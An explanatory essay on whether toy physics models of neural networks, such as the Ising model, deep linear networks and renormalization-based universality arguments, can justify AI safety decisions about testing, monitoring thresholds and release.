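# When toy physics models of neural networks should inform safety decisions

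## What toy models are and which safety decisions they are meant to inform

A toy model is a very simple, strongly idealized model that a researcher can solve exactly or inspect in full. Physicists have relied on such models for at least a century, and many now build them to study artificial neural networks, the systems behind modern AI. Some hope the results will inform safety decisions about what to test an AI system for, what to watch while it runs, and whether to release it. A toy model is false in most of its details, and whether it can support such a decision depends on both the model and the decision.

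A neural network is a mathematical function made of many small units, called neurons, arranged in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function to the next layer. A layer's width is the number of neurons in it. To train a network, engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. A computer then changes the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss. A language model is a large network trained this way to predict the next piece of a text.

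Researchers can record every weight in a neural network at every step of training, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, but the complexity of these networks stands in the way of a theory. Large systems often have hundreds of billions of weights and train on trillions of pieces of text. Smaller models are appealing because nobody can follow that many one by one.

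In the philosophy of science, a model's target is the real system we use the model to learn about, which here is usually a large trained network. An idealization is an assumption that modellers know to be false of the target but keep because it makes the model tractable. Treating a planet as a perfect sphere is an idealization, while ignoring its colour is only an omission because it assumes nothing false about the planet. Toy models are heavily idealized, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* reports that they usually predict poorly.

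Researchers disagree about what toy models are good for instead. Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, call the question unsettled and propose that the aim is to give individual scientists understanding. Luczak's *Talk about toy models* (2017) goes further and argues that a toy model can be useful without representing any target system. That may well be true in a physics seminar, but it doesn't help someone making a safety decision, because such a decision is always about an actual system.

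### A magnet made of arrows

The standard example from physics is the Ising model, which Wilhelm Lenz proposed in 1920 and gave to his student Ernst Ising. It represents a piece of iron, which can stay magnetic without an outside field. The model replaces each atom with an arrow that points up (+1) or down (−1). Only neighbouring arrows interact. A pair has energy −J if its arrows point the same way and +J if they point opposite ways. An arrangement with total energy E occurs with probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is a constant. Neighbouring arrows therefore tend to point the same way at low temperatures, and their directions become more random as the temperature rises.

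The average of all the arrows, called the magnetization, is the model's order parameter, a quantity whose value shows which phase the system is in. In a large flat sheet of arrows with no outside field, the magnetization is zero at high temperature. It stays zero as the sheet cools to a critical temperature, below which most of the arrows line up. An abrupt change in large-scale behaviour while a condition such as temperature varies smoothly is called a phase transition. *Origins of the Ising model* (de Oliveira, 2025) gives the result that C. N. Yang derived for the sheet in 1952, which is that just below the critical temperature, the magnetization grows as the eighth root of the distance to it. The eighth root of 0.01 is about 0.56, so cooling the sheet one per cent below the critical temperature produces a large share of the full magnetization.

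Ising himself never saw this transition. The task Lenz had set him concerned a three-dimensional solid, as *The Fate of Ernst Ising and the Fate of his Model* (2017) recounts, but he could solve only a single line of arrows. For that chain he found, in suitable units, the magnetization

m = sinh(H/kT) / √(sinh²(H/kT) + e^(−4J/kT)),

where H is the outside field. Set H to zero and m is zero too, at any temperature above absolute zero. The chain has no magnetic phase. Ising then argued that a three-dimensional model would not have one either, and here he was wrong: Rudolf Peierls showed in 1936 that order does appear in two dimensions, and his argument carries over to three.

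In a chain, reversing every arrow beyond some point creates just one mismatched pair. This takes 2J of energy no matter how many arrows flip, and heat can always supply that much. In a sheet, the energy needed to reverse a patch grows with the length of its border, so at low temperature large patches require too much. Ising's mathematics was correct, but he was wrong to extend his result to real magnets, because it depended on a seemingly convenient simplification to one dimension.

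### A network without its nonlinearity

Simon and colleagues list the Ising model among the solvable cases from which physicists learned their intuitions, and give the deep linear network as a counterpart in AI. A deep linear network is a neural network with the nonlinear function removed from every neuron. Each layer only multiplies its input by a table of weights, so all the layers together are equivalent to one such multiplication. Depth therefore adds nothing to what the network can compute, and the network would do badly on hard real-world problems. Its training is still interesting because the output depends on the product of the weights in different layers.

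Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solved this training process for a network with one hidden layer. They made further idealizations on the way: inputs with no correlations between them, vanishingly small training steps, and starting weights chosen so that different parts of the task do not interfere. The task then splits into separate patterns that link inputs to outputs, each with a strength s. Write u for how much of a pattern the network has picked up so far. If both layers start out equally small, u obeys

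τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is a time constant set by the size of the training steps. While u is tiny the right-hand side is tiny as well, and almost nothing happens. Growth then feeds on itself, and it stops as u approaches s. The time to get from u₀ to u₁ is

t = (τ/2s) ln[u₁(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u₁))].

A pattern of strength 1 that starts at one millionth needs about 5.8 units of time (in multiples of τ) to reach a tenth of its final value, and only 2.2 more to climb from a tenth to nine tenths. A pattern of strength 4 with the same start needs 1.6 and 0.55 units for the same two stages. By the time the network has mostly learned the stronger pattern, it has learned less than a ten-thousandth of the weaker one. The loss alone would show a long plateau, a sudden drop, another plateau and another drop.

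Saxe and colleagues trained a nonlinear network on the same artificial task, with 32 input patterns, and their formula approximated its learning curves reasonably well, though they said the match was "likely to be problem dependent". Simon and colleagues report a consistent pattern in later work on nonlinear networks, which often learned simpler functions before more complex ones. They also say that each solvable nonlinear model so far captures only part of the whole.

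Such jumps in training resemble the magnet's phase transition only loosely, though people often use the same term for both. For any given starting value, u follows a smooth curve, with no critical moment at which it first becomes nonzero. The step looks sharper when the starting weights are smaller, because the plateau gets longer while the climb takes the same time. It would become truly abrupt only in the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero, and real networks start from weights of some definite size.

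### Four kinds of claim and the decisions they go with

When somebody says that a toy model "shows" something about AI, they may mean at least four different things.

A toy model may be meant to show only that a behaviour is possible. Peierls showed that forces between neighbours are enough to produce order over long distances, which was not obvious before. The linear network shows that performance can improve abruptly without any change in the data or training settings. A claim like this can help developers decide whether to run a test. A developer who had planned to test a system's abilities at two points during training might test them at ten, since a flat stretch in performance is no evidence that it will stay flat. If the real network behaves differently, the developer will have run some unnecessary tests.

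A claim about mechanism is stronger, because it requires the target to behave as it does for the same reason as the model. In the linear network, the plateau exists because small weights in one layer multiply small weights in the next. Engineers who believed that this also caused sudden new abilities in a language model could build a monitor that tracks the growth of those weights and raises an alarm. If the abilities come from something else, the readings will stay flat while the behaviour changes, and the engineers will be worse off than if they had known they had no working monitor.

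Other claims are about when or how often something happens. Setting a threshold requires claims of this kind, whether the threshold is the amount of computing power above which a developer must run extra evaluations or the reading at which a monitor should trigger a shutdown. A model can be right about what happens and why, and still get these numbers wrong. Before Lenz and Ising, Pierre Weiss had a theory of magnets in which each molecule responds to a field proportional to the overall magnetization. Weiss's theory also has a phase transition, but the magnetization grows as the square root of the distance to the critical temperature, not the eighth root. At one per cent below the critical temperature, Weiss's theory gives 0.1 and Yang's result gives 0.56, leaving constant factors aside. Two models can therefore both predict a transition and still imply quite different alarm levels. The formula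 for the linear network is difficult to use for another reason. It requires the strength of each pattern in the data, and Simon and colleagues note that real data have so far defied simple characterization.

Finally, someone may claim that a model shows a behaviour stays within a bound, for instance that a system will give dangerous help in fewer than some stated fraction of cases, whatever users type. Such a claim would justify releasing a system, but it is the kind that current theory is least able to support. Simon and colleagues list a preference for accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds among the defining traits of the research they survey. An excellent average can hide the cases that matter. A failure that occurs in one conversation out of a million hardly changes the loss, but it happens a thousand times over a billion conversations.

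Toy models easily yield bounds. In the linear network with a small start, for example, a one-line proof shows that u never exceeds s. It is harder to get from a bound on the model to a bound on the target, and such extrapolation can fail, as Ising's did when he extended his result for the chain to three dimensions. A model may be adequate for one purpose and useless for another, so a good record on the first kind of claim does not carry over to the fourth.

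### When are cows really spherical?

Physicists who work on AI safety know about this problem. In July 2025 Apart Research and the research groups PIBBSS and Timaeus ran a weekend hackathon to draw physicists into the field. The organizers thought that AI safety lacked theory, that physics was the best bet for supplying it, and that physicists were particularly good at building toy models. But in the announcement they also asked when linear approximations of neural networks can be trusted and when a toy model no longer applies. They warned against "conflating an analogy with universal law" and said that terms such as universality, the idea that systems with different details can share the same large-scale behaviour, might not map cleanly onto AI.

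The same announcement asked for quantitative bounds on AI behaviour, with the eventual goal of guarantees that hold even for systems more capable than present tests can cover. That is the most demanding of the four kinds of claim, and it still attracts interest. PIBBSS, since renamed Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), has set up a research division that applies statistical physics to the inner workings of networks. PrincInt's *Introducing PIRAMID* presents it as a basis for alignment methods that can scale. The keynote at an April 2026 workshop, summarized in *Statistical physics for ambitious interpretability*, raised the prospect of high-confidence statistical guarantees about what a model can do and how it fails. Simon and colleagues name rigorous foundations for safety work among the goals of their theory, and argue that it is hard to regulate a technology we cannot clearly describe.

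*When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* (2026), by Ziming Liu, an AI researcher trained in physics, is the fullest recent defence of toy models. Liu uses the example of a spherical cow. An animal's heat loss depends mainly on its size and not on its exact shape, so a sphere is a good enough model for studying heat loss, though not for studying how cows walk. Liu then observes that AI has an advantage over physics, because researchers can simplify the network and the data separately. They can study simple networks on simple data, which most theorems are about, train a full-scale language model on an artificial task, or fit a simple network to complicated real data. Liu calls all three toy models and excludes only complex networks on complex data. This definition is broad, since it includes full-scale language models, which nobody can solve even when the training task is a puzzle.

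Liu addresses the usual objection to toy models, that what works in one may fail in the real model or work there for entirely different reasons. He proposes interpolation, which means building a series of intermediate systems between the two and changing one feature at a time. In a project he supervised, an image-generating model behaved oddly on a standard image dataset. A student reproduced the behaviour with a small network and two-dimensional data, but could not tell whether the cause was the same. Liu advised going back to the large network and cutting the data down to ten images, one for each category. If the behaviour changes at some step in such a series, that step shows which simplification mattered.

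This is a good reply for claims about mechanism. It would have caught Ising's mistake if anyone had been able to solve the wider strips between the chain and the sheet and see the order build up. It is less useful for thresholds and bounds, because interpolation works when researchers can train the systems along the path and observe the behaviour in question at the far end. A developer can't make that observation if the failure is too rare to show up in testing or the model does not exist yet.

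In an earlier post, *What's the difference* (2026), Liu writes that as networks grow, a phenomenon may become more pronounced, fade, or turn into something else. He is betting on the first and the last. A phenomenon that turns into another is still a discovery for a scientist, but it is a problem for an engineer who has built a monitor around the original, because the monitor now checks for the wrong thing.

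Liu makes modest claims for the approach. In *Physics of AI Requires Mindset Shifts*, from December 2025, he compares the field to astronomy in the time of Tycho Brahe, who gathered the observations that Kepler and then Newton worked from. He also agreed with a student who doubted that physics suits every problem in AI. Liu's *When should I use physics of AI?* answers its title question with "When it works." That is sensible advice in research, because a researcher whose method fails loses a few months and can try another. But a developer about to release a system has to judge beforehand whether the method works.

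## Universality classes: when small-scale details stop mattering

In a few parts of physics, universality lets researchers work out in advance which of a toy model's omissions will matter. A universality class is a set of systems that differ in detail but share their large-scale behaviour, either near a phase transition or in some limit. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, gives the rainbow as an everyday example of universality. Raindrops vary in size and shape from one shower to the next, but the bows always have the same spacing. A toy model in the same class as its target can be quite wrong about the atoms and still give correct answers to certain questions about the whole.

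Physicists group systems into universality classes by renormalization, which repeats two steps. The first, coarse-graining, averages out fine detail, for example by replacing each small group of components with a single component that represents it. The second, rescaling, shrinks all distances so that the new components sit as close together as the old ones did. The result is a model of the same system as it would look from further away. Lesne's *Regularization, renormalization, and renormalization groups* describes this as a flow through a space of models, in which each round moves a model to a new point. A fixed point is a model that the two steps leave unchanged. Models that flow to the same fixed point look the same from far enough away, so they belong to the same universality class.

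Near a fixed point, each round of coarse-graining multiplies every small deviation from it by a constant factor. Physicists call a detail relevant if its factor is greater than one, so the deviation grows, irrelevant if the factor is less than one, so the deviation fades, and marginal if the factor is exactly one. These terms have little to do with how big a detail looks at the start, so a relevant detail can begin tiny and end up dominating.

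### Adding up random numbers

The simplest example needs no physics. Take many independent random numbers from the same distribution, with mean zero. Add them in pairs, divide each sum by √2, and repeat with the results. Adding two independent numbers doubles the variance (the average squared distance from the mean), and dividing by √2 halves it, so the variance stays the same each round. Jona-Lasinio, in *Renormalization Group and Probability Theory*, treats this as a renormalization, with pairing as the coarse-graining and division as the rescaling. The fixed point is the bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, because the sum of two independent Gaussian numbers is also Gaussian.

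To see how other distributions get there, it helps to describe them by their cumulants, a series of numbers that together capture a distribution's shape. The first is the mean and the second is the variance. The third and fourth, after division by suitable powers of the variance, are the skewness, which measures lopsidedness, and the excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are compared with a Gaussian's. For a Gaussian, every cumulant after the second is zero. Cumulants of independent numbers add, so pairing doubles them all, and dividing by √2 then divides the r-th one by 2^(r/2). Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025), in *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, write the combined effect of one round as

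κᵣ → 2^(1 − r/2) κᵣ.

Each doubling of the number of terms leaves the variance (r = 2) unchanged, divides the skewness by √2 and the excess kurtosis by 2, and shrinks higher cumulants faster still. The cumulants that shrink are irrelevant in the technical sense, as *Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) explains with the example of coins. The mean would grow by a factor of √2 with each doubling, so it has to start at zero.

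The central limit theorem illustrates what one would like to have for a toy model: a list of the details that do not matter, and the rate at which each stops mattering. A coin that counts as +1 or −1 has an excess kurtosis of −2, and an ordinary die has about −1.27. After ten doublings, the sums of 1,024 tosses or throws have excess kurtoses of roughly −0.002 and −0.001. Waiting times between random events, such as the clicks of a Geiger counter, follow an exponential distribution, which is much further from normal, with a skewness of 2 and an excess kurtosis of 6. For the sum of 1,024 waiting times, these fall to about 0.06 and 0.006. Once all three sums are scaled to the same variance, their central parts are almost impossible to tell apart.

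The theorem requires a finite variance, however, and some distributions don't have one. If the chance of a value above x falls off as x^(−μ), with μ less than 2, very large values are common enough to make the variance infinite, and dividing by √2 in each round doesn't keep the sums from spreading. Calvo, Cuchí and colleagues (2010), in *Generalized Central Limit Theorem and Renormalization Group*, change the rescaling and find different fixed points, the Lévy stable laws. *Theory of Financial Risk* shows how differently such sums behave. With μ = 3/2, the largest of 10,000 draws is typically around 450, and the sum's fluctuations are of the same order, so a single draw can account for much of the fluctuation. For exponential waiting times with a mean of one, the largest of 10,000 is only about 9.

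Real quantities usually have an upper limit, which makes their variance finite. Lesne notes that sums of moderately many such numbers then follow the Lévy law, and only sums of very many become Gaussian. The class a researcher assigns to the sums would therefore depend on how many numbers are added.

### The tails converge last

Even when the variance is finite, the bell curve is a good approximation only near the middle. According to *Subleading-order theory for condensation transitions in large deviations of sums* (2025), for most distributions a sum of about 30 terms is enough for the bell curve to approximate typical fluctuations, but the probability of a large fluctuation depends on how the tails of the original distribution decay. *Everything you wanted to know about Data Analysis and Fitting* (2012) describes the convergence in the tails as extremely slow.

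The sum of 100 exponential waiting times, each with a mean of one, has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. The chance that the sum exceeds 120 is 2.8 per cent, and the Gaussian gives 2.3 per cent, which is close enough for most purposes. The chance that it exceeds 150 is about 6 in a million, but the Gaussian gives 0.3 in a million, which is too low by a factor of twenty. For coins, the Gaussian probability is too high. A hundred fair coins all come up heads with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and the Gaussian probability of a result that extreme is about ten million times higher. The difference between coins and waiting times has almost vanished in the middle of the curve but is still very large at the edges. For fluctuations of this size, *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008) concludes that the central limit theorem "yields no useful information".

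Adding more terms widens the region where the Gaussian works, but slowly. A typical fluctuation of a sum of N terms grows as N^(1/2). *Theory of Financial Risk* derives that the Gaussian region grows as N^(2/3), or N^(3/4) if the original distribution is symmetric, provided its tails fall off fast enough. If the tails follow a power law with a finite variance, the region grows barely faster than the typical fluctuation. Rare failures lie in the tails, so an engineer who needs their probability still needs the details that the universal law leaves out.

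### Magnets and fluids

Unlike the random numbers above, the arrows in an Ising magnet are not independent. At high temperature, each arrow influences only those nearby, and sums over large blocks of arrows still approach a Gaussian. As the temperature nears its critical value, that influence extends further. Jona-Lasinio describes a critical point as one where the central limit theorem fails and the sums, rescaled differently, approach a different limit.

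Leo Kadanoff proposed a way of coarse-graining a magnet that Batterman illustrates with a sheet of 81 arrows. The method divides the sheet into nine blocks of nine and replaces each block with one arrow that points the way most of its arrows do. It then shrinks the picture by a factor of three, calculates how strongly the new arrows affect each other, and repeats the process. Every round divides the correlation length, the distance over which arrows tend to fluctuate together, by three. At a fixed point, another round leaves the correlation length unchanged, so it must be zero or infinite. If it is zero, the arrows are either independent of each other or all point the same way and no longer fluctuate. The critical case is an infinite correlation length, with patches of aligned arrows of every size.

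A magnet slightly above its critical temperature looks more disordered after each round, and one slightly below it looks more ordered. The distance from the critical temperature is therefore a relevant detail. An outside magnetic field is another. How fast they grow determines the critical exponents, which are the powers in laws such as the eighth-root law for the flat sheet. If blocks k arrows wide multiply the distance from the critical temperature by λ, the correlation length grows as that distance to the power −ν, where

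ν = ln k / ln λ.

In the three-dimensional Ising model ν is about 0.63, so each round with blocks three arrows wide multiplies the distance by about 5.7.

The magnetization exponent, β, is 1/8 for a flat sheet and about 0.326 in three dimensions. *Bootstrapping the 3d Ising Stress Tensor* (Chang, Dommes and colleagues, 2024) has the most precise calculation, with ν = 0.62997097 and a further exponent, η = 0.036297612. The standard relation β = ν(1 + η)/2 then gives 0.3264.

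Fluids have the same exponent, though they contain no arrows. Below a fluid's critical temperature, liquid and vapour can coexist at different densities. The difference in density is the order parameter, and it falls to zero at the critical temperature, just as magnetization does. In 1945 E. A. Guggenheim plotted the densities of eight fluids, dividing each fluid's density and temperature by their values at its critical point. Batterman recounts that the data for all eight fell on a single curve, which physicists call a data collapse. Later experiments measured β directly, and the values below come from tables in *Ising Universality in Three Dimensions* and *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems*.

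| System | Measured β |
|---|---|
| Simple fluid, liquid and vapour | 0.324 ± 0.002 |
| Simple fluid, liquid and vapour (another experiment) | 0.341 ± 0.002 |
| Nitroethane with cyclohexane, benzonitrile with isooctane | 0.325 ± 0.005 |
| Perfluoroheptane with carbon tetrachloride | 0.324 ± 0.005 |
| Sodium with ammonia | 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Carbon tetrachloride with tetradecafluoromethylcyclohexane | 0.289 ± 0.006 |
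| The magnet U₃P₄ | 0.315 ± 0.015 |

Most of these agree with 0.326, and none is near the value of 1/2 from Weiss's theory. Two, 0.341 and 0.289, differ from 0.326 by six or seven times their stated errors. *Improved high-temperature expansion* concludes that the results "substantially agree" and mentions small discrepancies, which seems fair for the table as a whole. An exponent is exact only in the limit of approaching the critical point, so an experiment that stays too far away will measure a different value. In fluids made of charged particles, the range of temperatures with Ising behaviour may be extremely small, according to *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*. Outside that range they behave as in Weiss's theory, which made their classification controversial for a long time.

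### Which details are relevant?

Kadanoff hypothesized that a system's universality class depends only on its dimension and the symmetry of its ordered state. An Ising magnet, for example, has two equivalent ordered states, up and down. The kind of atom and the strength of the forces do not matter, and neither does whether the arrows interact only with their nearest neighbours or also with the next ones along, as long as the forces are short-range. Replacing atoms with arrows was by far the cruder of Ising's simplifications, but it did not affect the universality class. His mistake came from replacing a solid with a chain, which changed the dimension.

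A small break in symmetry can also change the universality class. Suppose the arrows can point in any direction in space, but the forces between them slightly favour one axis. Even a very weak preference grows with each round of coarse-graining, and close enough to the critical temperature the magnet has the exponents of the Ising model. A modeller who ignored the preference because it was small would put the magnet in the wrong class. Lesne adds that random variation from place to place can also be relevant and lead to entirely new critical behaviour.

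Physicists also sometimes put systems in the wrong class. Batterman groups superfluid helium, a liquid that flows without friction, with ordinary fluids and three-dimensional magnets. He relies on values of β that Kadanoff published in 1971: 0.359 for helium, 0.35 for carbon dioxide and xenon, and 0.315 for the Ising model. These values looked the same within the errors of the time. But helium's order parameter behaves like an arrow that can turn freely in a plane. This symmetry differs from the Ising model's, so physicists now assign helium to a different class. Helium's β is close to 0.35, about 0.02 from the modern Ising value, so rough agreement on a single exponent is weak evidence that two systems belong to the same class.

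### What universality leaves open

A universality class determines the form of a transition but not where it occurs. Water and carbon dioxide belong to the same class, but water's critical temperature is 647 kelvin and carbon dioxide's is 304 kelvin, and neither can be calculated from the class.

Toy models have the same limitation when compared with each other. In a flat Ising magnet whose arrows form a square grid, each arrow has four neighbours, and the critical temperature is about 2.27 in units of J/k, the coupling strength divided by Boltzmann's constant. In a triangular grid, each arrow has six neighbours, and the critical temperature is about 3.64. The exponent is 1/8 in both cases, and even the constant in front of the eighth root is nearly the same, at 1.22 for the square grid and 1.20 for the triangular one. Yet at a temperature of 3, the square sheet has no magnetization and the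 triangular one has 94 per cent of its maximum. Someone who knew the universality class but assumed the wrong grid would therefore be wrong about whether the sheet is magnetized at that temperature.

In Kadanoff's definition, as Batterman presents it, changing an irrelevant detail leaves the mathematical form of the magnetization the same. But the change shifts the critical temperature, and it multiplies the distance from that temperature, the external magnetic field and the magnetization by constants that depend on the detail. Finding these constants requires measuring the particular system or calculating them from its details.

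*There's plenty of room in the middle* (Goldenfeld, 2024) defends very simple models and gives the example of superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a transition temperature. In 1957 John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained them with a model that replaces the complicated attraction between electrons with a single constant, V. Their formula for the transition temperature contains the factor e^(−1/NV), where N measures how many electron states are available. If NV is 0.30 rather than 0.25, the factor nearly doubles. The model accounts for superconductivity very well, but a small error in NV makes the predicted temperature badly wrong. To calculate the temperature accurately for actual metals, later theorists had to put back details of how the atoms vibrate and how electrons repel each other.

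Knowing a neural network's universality class would therefore not be enough to set a safety threshold. Developers would still have to test the network itself, or something very similar, to find where the behaviour sets in.

### What a claim of universality has to supply

To claim that a toy model and its target belong to the same universality class, one first needs a coarse-graining rule. For random numbers, the rule is to add pairs and divide by √2, and for magnets, it is to combine neighbouring arrows and shrink the picture. The rule must apply to both the toy model and the target, and it must produce another model of the same general kind so that it can be repeated.

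The claimant must then identify a fixed point and show that repeating the rule moves both systems towards it. Two models can both have an abrupt transition without sharing a fixed point, as the two-dimensional and three-dimensional Ising models do.

The omitted details also have to be irrelevant, and modellers have to show that they are. Philosophers disagree about whether showing this is what explains the shared behaviour, but without it there is no reason to trust the toy model over a rival that omits different details. For sums of random numbers, a theorem shows it. For three-dimensional magnets, physicists rely on somewhat weaker support, the agreement between approximate calculations, simulations and experiments. As of 2022, there was no proof that the critical Ising model in three dimensions approaches the kind of scale-free theory that Chang and colleagues assume. *100 Years of the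 (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022) describes the problem as "widely open". A claim about neural networks could reasonably be held to this lower standard, but it would then need comparable measurements.

Those measurements can be critical exponents, preferably several of them, or a data collapse like Guggenheim's. A recent experiment shows how demanding a good test can be. In *Experimental observation of conformal field theory spectra*, Sun, Le and colleagues (2026) arranged 7 to 35 atoms in a chain and used lasers to tune it to a quantum phase transition, which is a transition at zero temperature. The transition is in the class of the two-dimensional Ising model, with time acting as the second dimension. For this class, theory predicts that the lowest energies the chain absorbs to reach states symmetric about its middle are in the ratio 2:4:6:8, and that each is inversely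 proportional to the chain's length.

In the longer chains, the four energies had these ratios, and multiplying the energies by the chain's length gave the same values for each chain. The theory does not predict the energies themselves, because they depend on the speed at which disturbances travel along the chain, and that speed is not universal. The shortest chain, which had only seven atoms, did not fit the pattern. Its atoms and forces were the same as in the other chains, but even its second energy level was too high for the large-scale theory to apply.

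## Minimal-model explanations and whether neural networks form universality classes

Philosophers disagree about why a model as unrealistic as the Ising magnet can explain anything about a real fluid. The common answer is that a good model resembles its target in the respects that matter. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, reject this answer for what they call minimal models, which get a large-scale behaviour right and almost everything else wrong. They argue that such a model explains the behaviour because someone has shown that the details separating the model from its target are irrelevant. If they are right, a toy model can explain a neural network's behaviour without closely resembling the network, but only if someone shows that the differences are irrelevant to that behaviour.

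### A fluid made of hopping particles

Their main example is the lattice gas automaton, a model of flowing liquid. Povich (2016) sets out its rules in *Minimal Models and the Generalized Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*. Particles sit on a flat grid in which every point has six neighbours. At each time step, every particle moves to the next point in its direction of travel. If particles meet and their momenta add up to zero, as in a head-on collision, their directions turn by 60 degrees. The model leaves out molecules and the forces between them, and all its particles move at the same speed.

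When a computer runs thousands of these particles for thousands of steps and averages over neighbouring points, the averages behave very much like a real fluid. In a channel, for example, the flow has a parabolic profile, fastest in the middle and zero at the walls, like slow water in a pipe. Engineers calculate such flows with the Navier–Stokes equations, which work for water, air and oil and include molecular details only through a few measured constants such as viscosity.

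Batterman and Rice list three features that the model shares with these fluids. Locality means that each particle influences only others nearby. Conservation means that collisions change neither the number of particles nor their total momentum. Symmetry means that the fluid behaves the same way in every direction. The model's grid has only just enough symmetry for this. In the 1970s physicists tried a square grid with four directions, and the large-scale flow depended on its direction relative to the grid lines. Neither grid looks like water, so resemblance would not have helped physicists choose between them.

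### The argument, premise by premise

The argument of Batterman and Rice has roughly these steps:

1. Some large-scale behaviours occur in many systems whose small-scale details are very different.
2. A minimal model can reproduce such a behaviour while misrepresenting most of those details.
3. Listing the features that the model and the real systems share does not explain this. It leaves open why those features are necessary, why the other details do not matter, and why such different systems share the features at all.
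4. A procedure such as renormalization answers these questions, by showing which details make no difference and which systems flow to the same fixed point.
5. The minimal model and the real systems flow to the same fixed point.

They conclude that the model explains the behaviour because its differences from the real systems are irrelevant, not because it represents those systems accurately. Few people would dispute the first two premises. Most of the philosophical debate concerns the third, but anyone basing a decision on a model should worry more about the fifth, because that premise concerns the actual target.

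Batterman and Rice also apply the argument to biology. R. A. Fisher explained in 1930 why many species have about as many males as females. When males are scarce, a newborn male has better mating prospects than a newborn female, so genes for having sons spread until the advantage is gone. Most details of a species' life don't affect this balance, but the resources needed to raise each sex do. If a son took twice the resources of a daughter, the balance would settle at one son for every two daughters. Biologists have no renormalization procedure for animal populations, and Povich notes that Batterman and Rice do not say what should take its place. Someone who extends their argument to neural networks would also need to say what replaces renormalization.

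### Lange's objections and McKenna's replies

Lange (2015), in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, objects that the account gets the direction of explanation wrong. If the lattice gas explains water because both belong to one universality class, then water should equally explain the lattice gas, but scientists never explain a simple model by pointing to a complicated real system. McKenna (2021), in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that Lange has mistaken what needs explaining. Batterman and Rice want to explain why so many different fluids flow alike. The demonstration that the fluids' differences are irrelevant explains this pattern, and neither the model nor any single fluid does.

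On McKenna's account, the model explains nothing about a particular system until someone has made the demonstration. A toy model alone would therefore give no support to a developer with one network to release.

Lange also argues that the account is a version of the view it rejects, since flowing to the same fixed point is a feature the model and the water share. McKenna is willing to call it a shared feature, but replies that modellers can't use it to determine how accurate a model must be, and that it explains something only because of the procedure behind it. For the practical use of models, the dispute is largely about labels, because both sides agree that the model and the water must flow to the same fixed point.

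Lange's remaining objection is to the third premise. He says a symmetry can explain how a fluid behaves even if nobody can explain why the fluid has that symmetry. McKenna answers that without the wider story, the match between model and fluid might be "a helpful coincidence of mathematical detail". Researchers could still use the model to make predictions if they were confident enough in it, but they would not know how far to trust it in new conditions.

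### Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls

Povich agrees with Lange on this last point. Apples, tomatoes and bowling balls all roll down a slope because they are roughly spherical. We can know that colour makes no difference without knowing why it makes none, or why apples and bowling balls are both round. Povich adds that renormalization would not answer such questions anyway. It shows that certain details are irrelevant, but not why water has the required symmetry and some other liquids lack it. Liquid crystals, for example, often consist of rod-shaped molecules that tend to align in one direction, so the ordinary Navier–Stokes equations do not describe them accurately. Researchers had to study liquid crystals themselves to find this out.

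In Povich's account, a model explains a behaviour by accurately representing what that behaviour depends on. We can therefore also use the model to work out what would happen if those things were different, as Fisher's model allows for cases where sons take more parental resources to raise than daughters. Physicists still need renormalization on this account, but as a method for discovering which features matter. Povich's account is probably the more useful one for engineers, who often need to know what will happen if they change the training data or enlarge the network.

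### Two kinds of renormalization argument

Franklin (2018), in *On the Renormalisation Group Explanation of Universality*, asks whether physicists have shown that different systems flow to the same fixed point. Calculating the critical exponents of each system separately would not explain why they agree. To illustrate, he imagines a traveller who finds that in every house of a foreign country, the youngest child sleeps with its head lower than its feet. Each family gives a different reason, such as making the child taller or keeping its head cool, but these separate reasons don't explain why all the families share the custom.

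Franklin thinks that real-space renormalization, which includes Kadanoff's method of merging blocks of arrows, does not explain why magnets and fluids share the Ising exponents. It starts from a model of one kind of system, such as a magnet, and shows which details of that model are irrelevant. It does not show that a fluid, which has no arrows, flows to the same fixed point. Physicists can translate the arrows into filled and empty cells of a fluid, but that translation is a separate argument and still a crude picture of a real fluid. Applying the Ising exponents to fluids on this basis assumes universality.

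The field-theoretic method starts from the order parameter, which fluids have as well as magnets, and treats it as a quantity φ that varies smoothly from place to place. Physicists write the energy near the critical point as a sum of a few terms, which contain φ², φ⁴ and the rate at which φ changes across space. Other details of the system enter as additional terms, and the method can test whole families of these at once. In d dimensions, a term with the p-th power of φ is irrelevant if

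p − d(p − 2)/2 < 0.

In three dimensions this eliminates every power above the sixth, and a more careful calculation eliminates the sixth as well. In two dimensions the left-hand side equals 2 for every p, so this test eliminates nothing. Where the argument works, it covers even systems nobody has modelled, provided they have the right dimension, symmetry and type of order parameter. Franklin therefore accepts it as an explanation of universality, though he admits physicists usually can't write down the terms that distinguish one real system from another.

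A calculation on a simplified neural network resembles the real-space method. It can show which features of that network matter. To extend the result to a language model, a theorist would need a general way to describe how the two networks can differ and a reason why those differences become negligible.

### What all sides require

Despite their disagreements, these philosophers would set much the same conditions for using a simple model in place of a complex system. The modeller has to name the behaviour in question, since a magnet and a fluid share critical exponents and little else. The modeller also needs a reason, beyond a good match in a few cases, to think that the omitted details make no difference to that behaviour. Finally, the complex system has to have the features on which the behaviour depends, as water does but liquid crystals do not.

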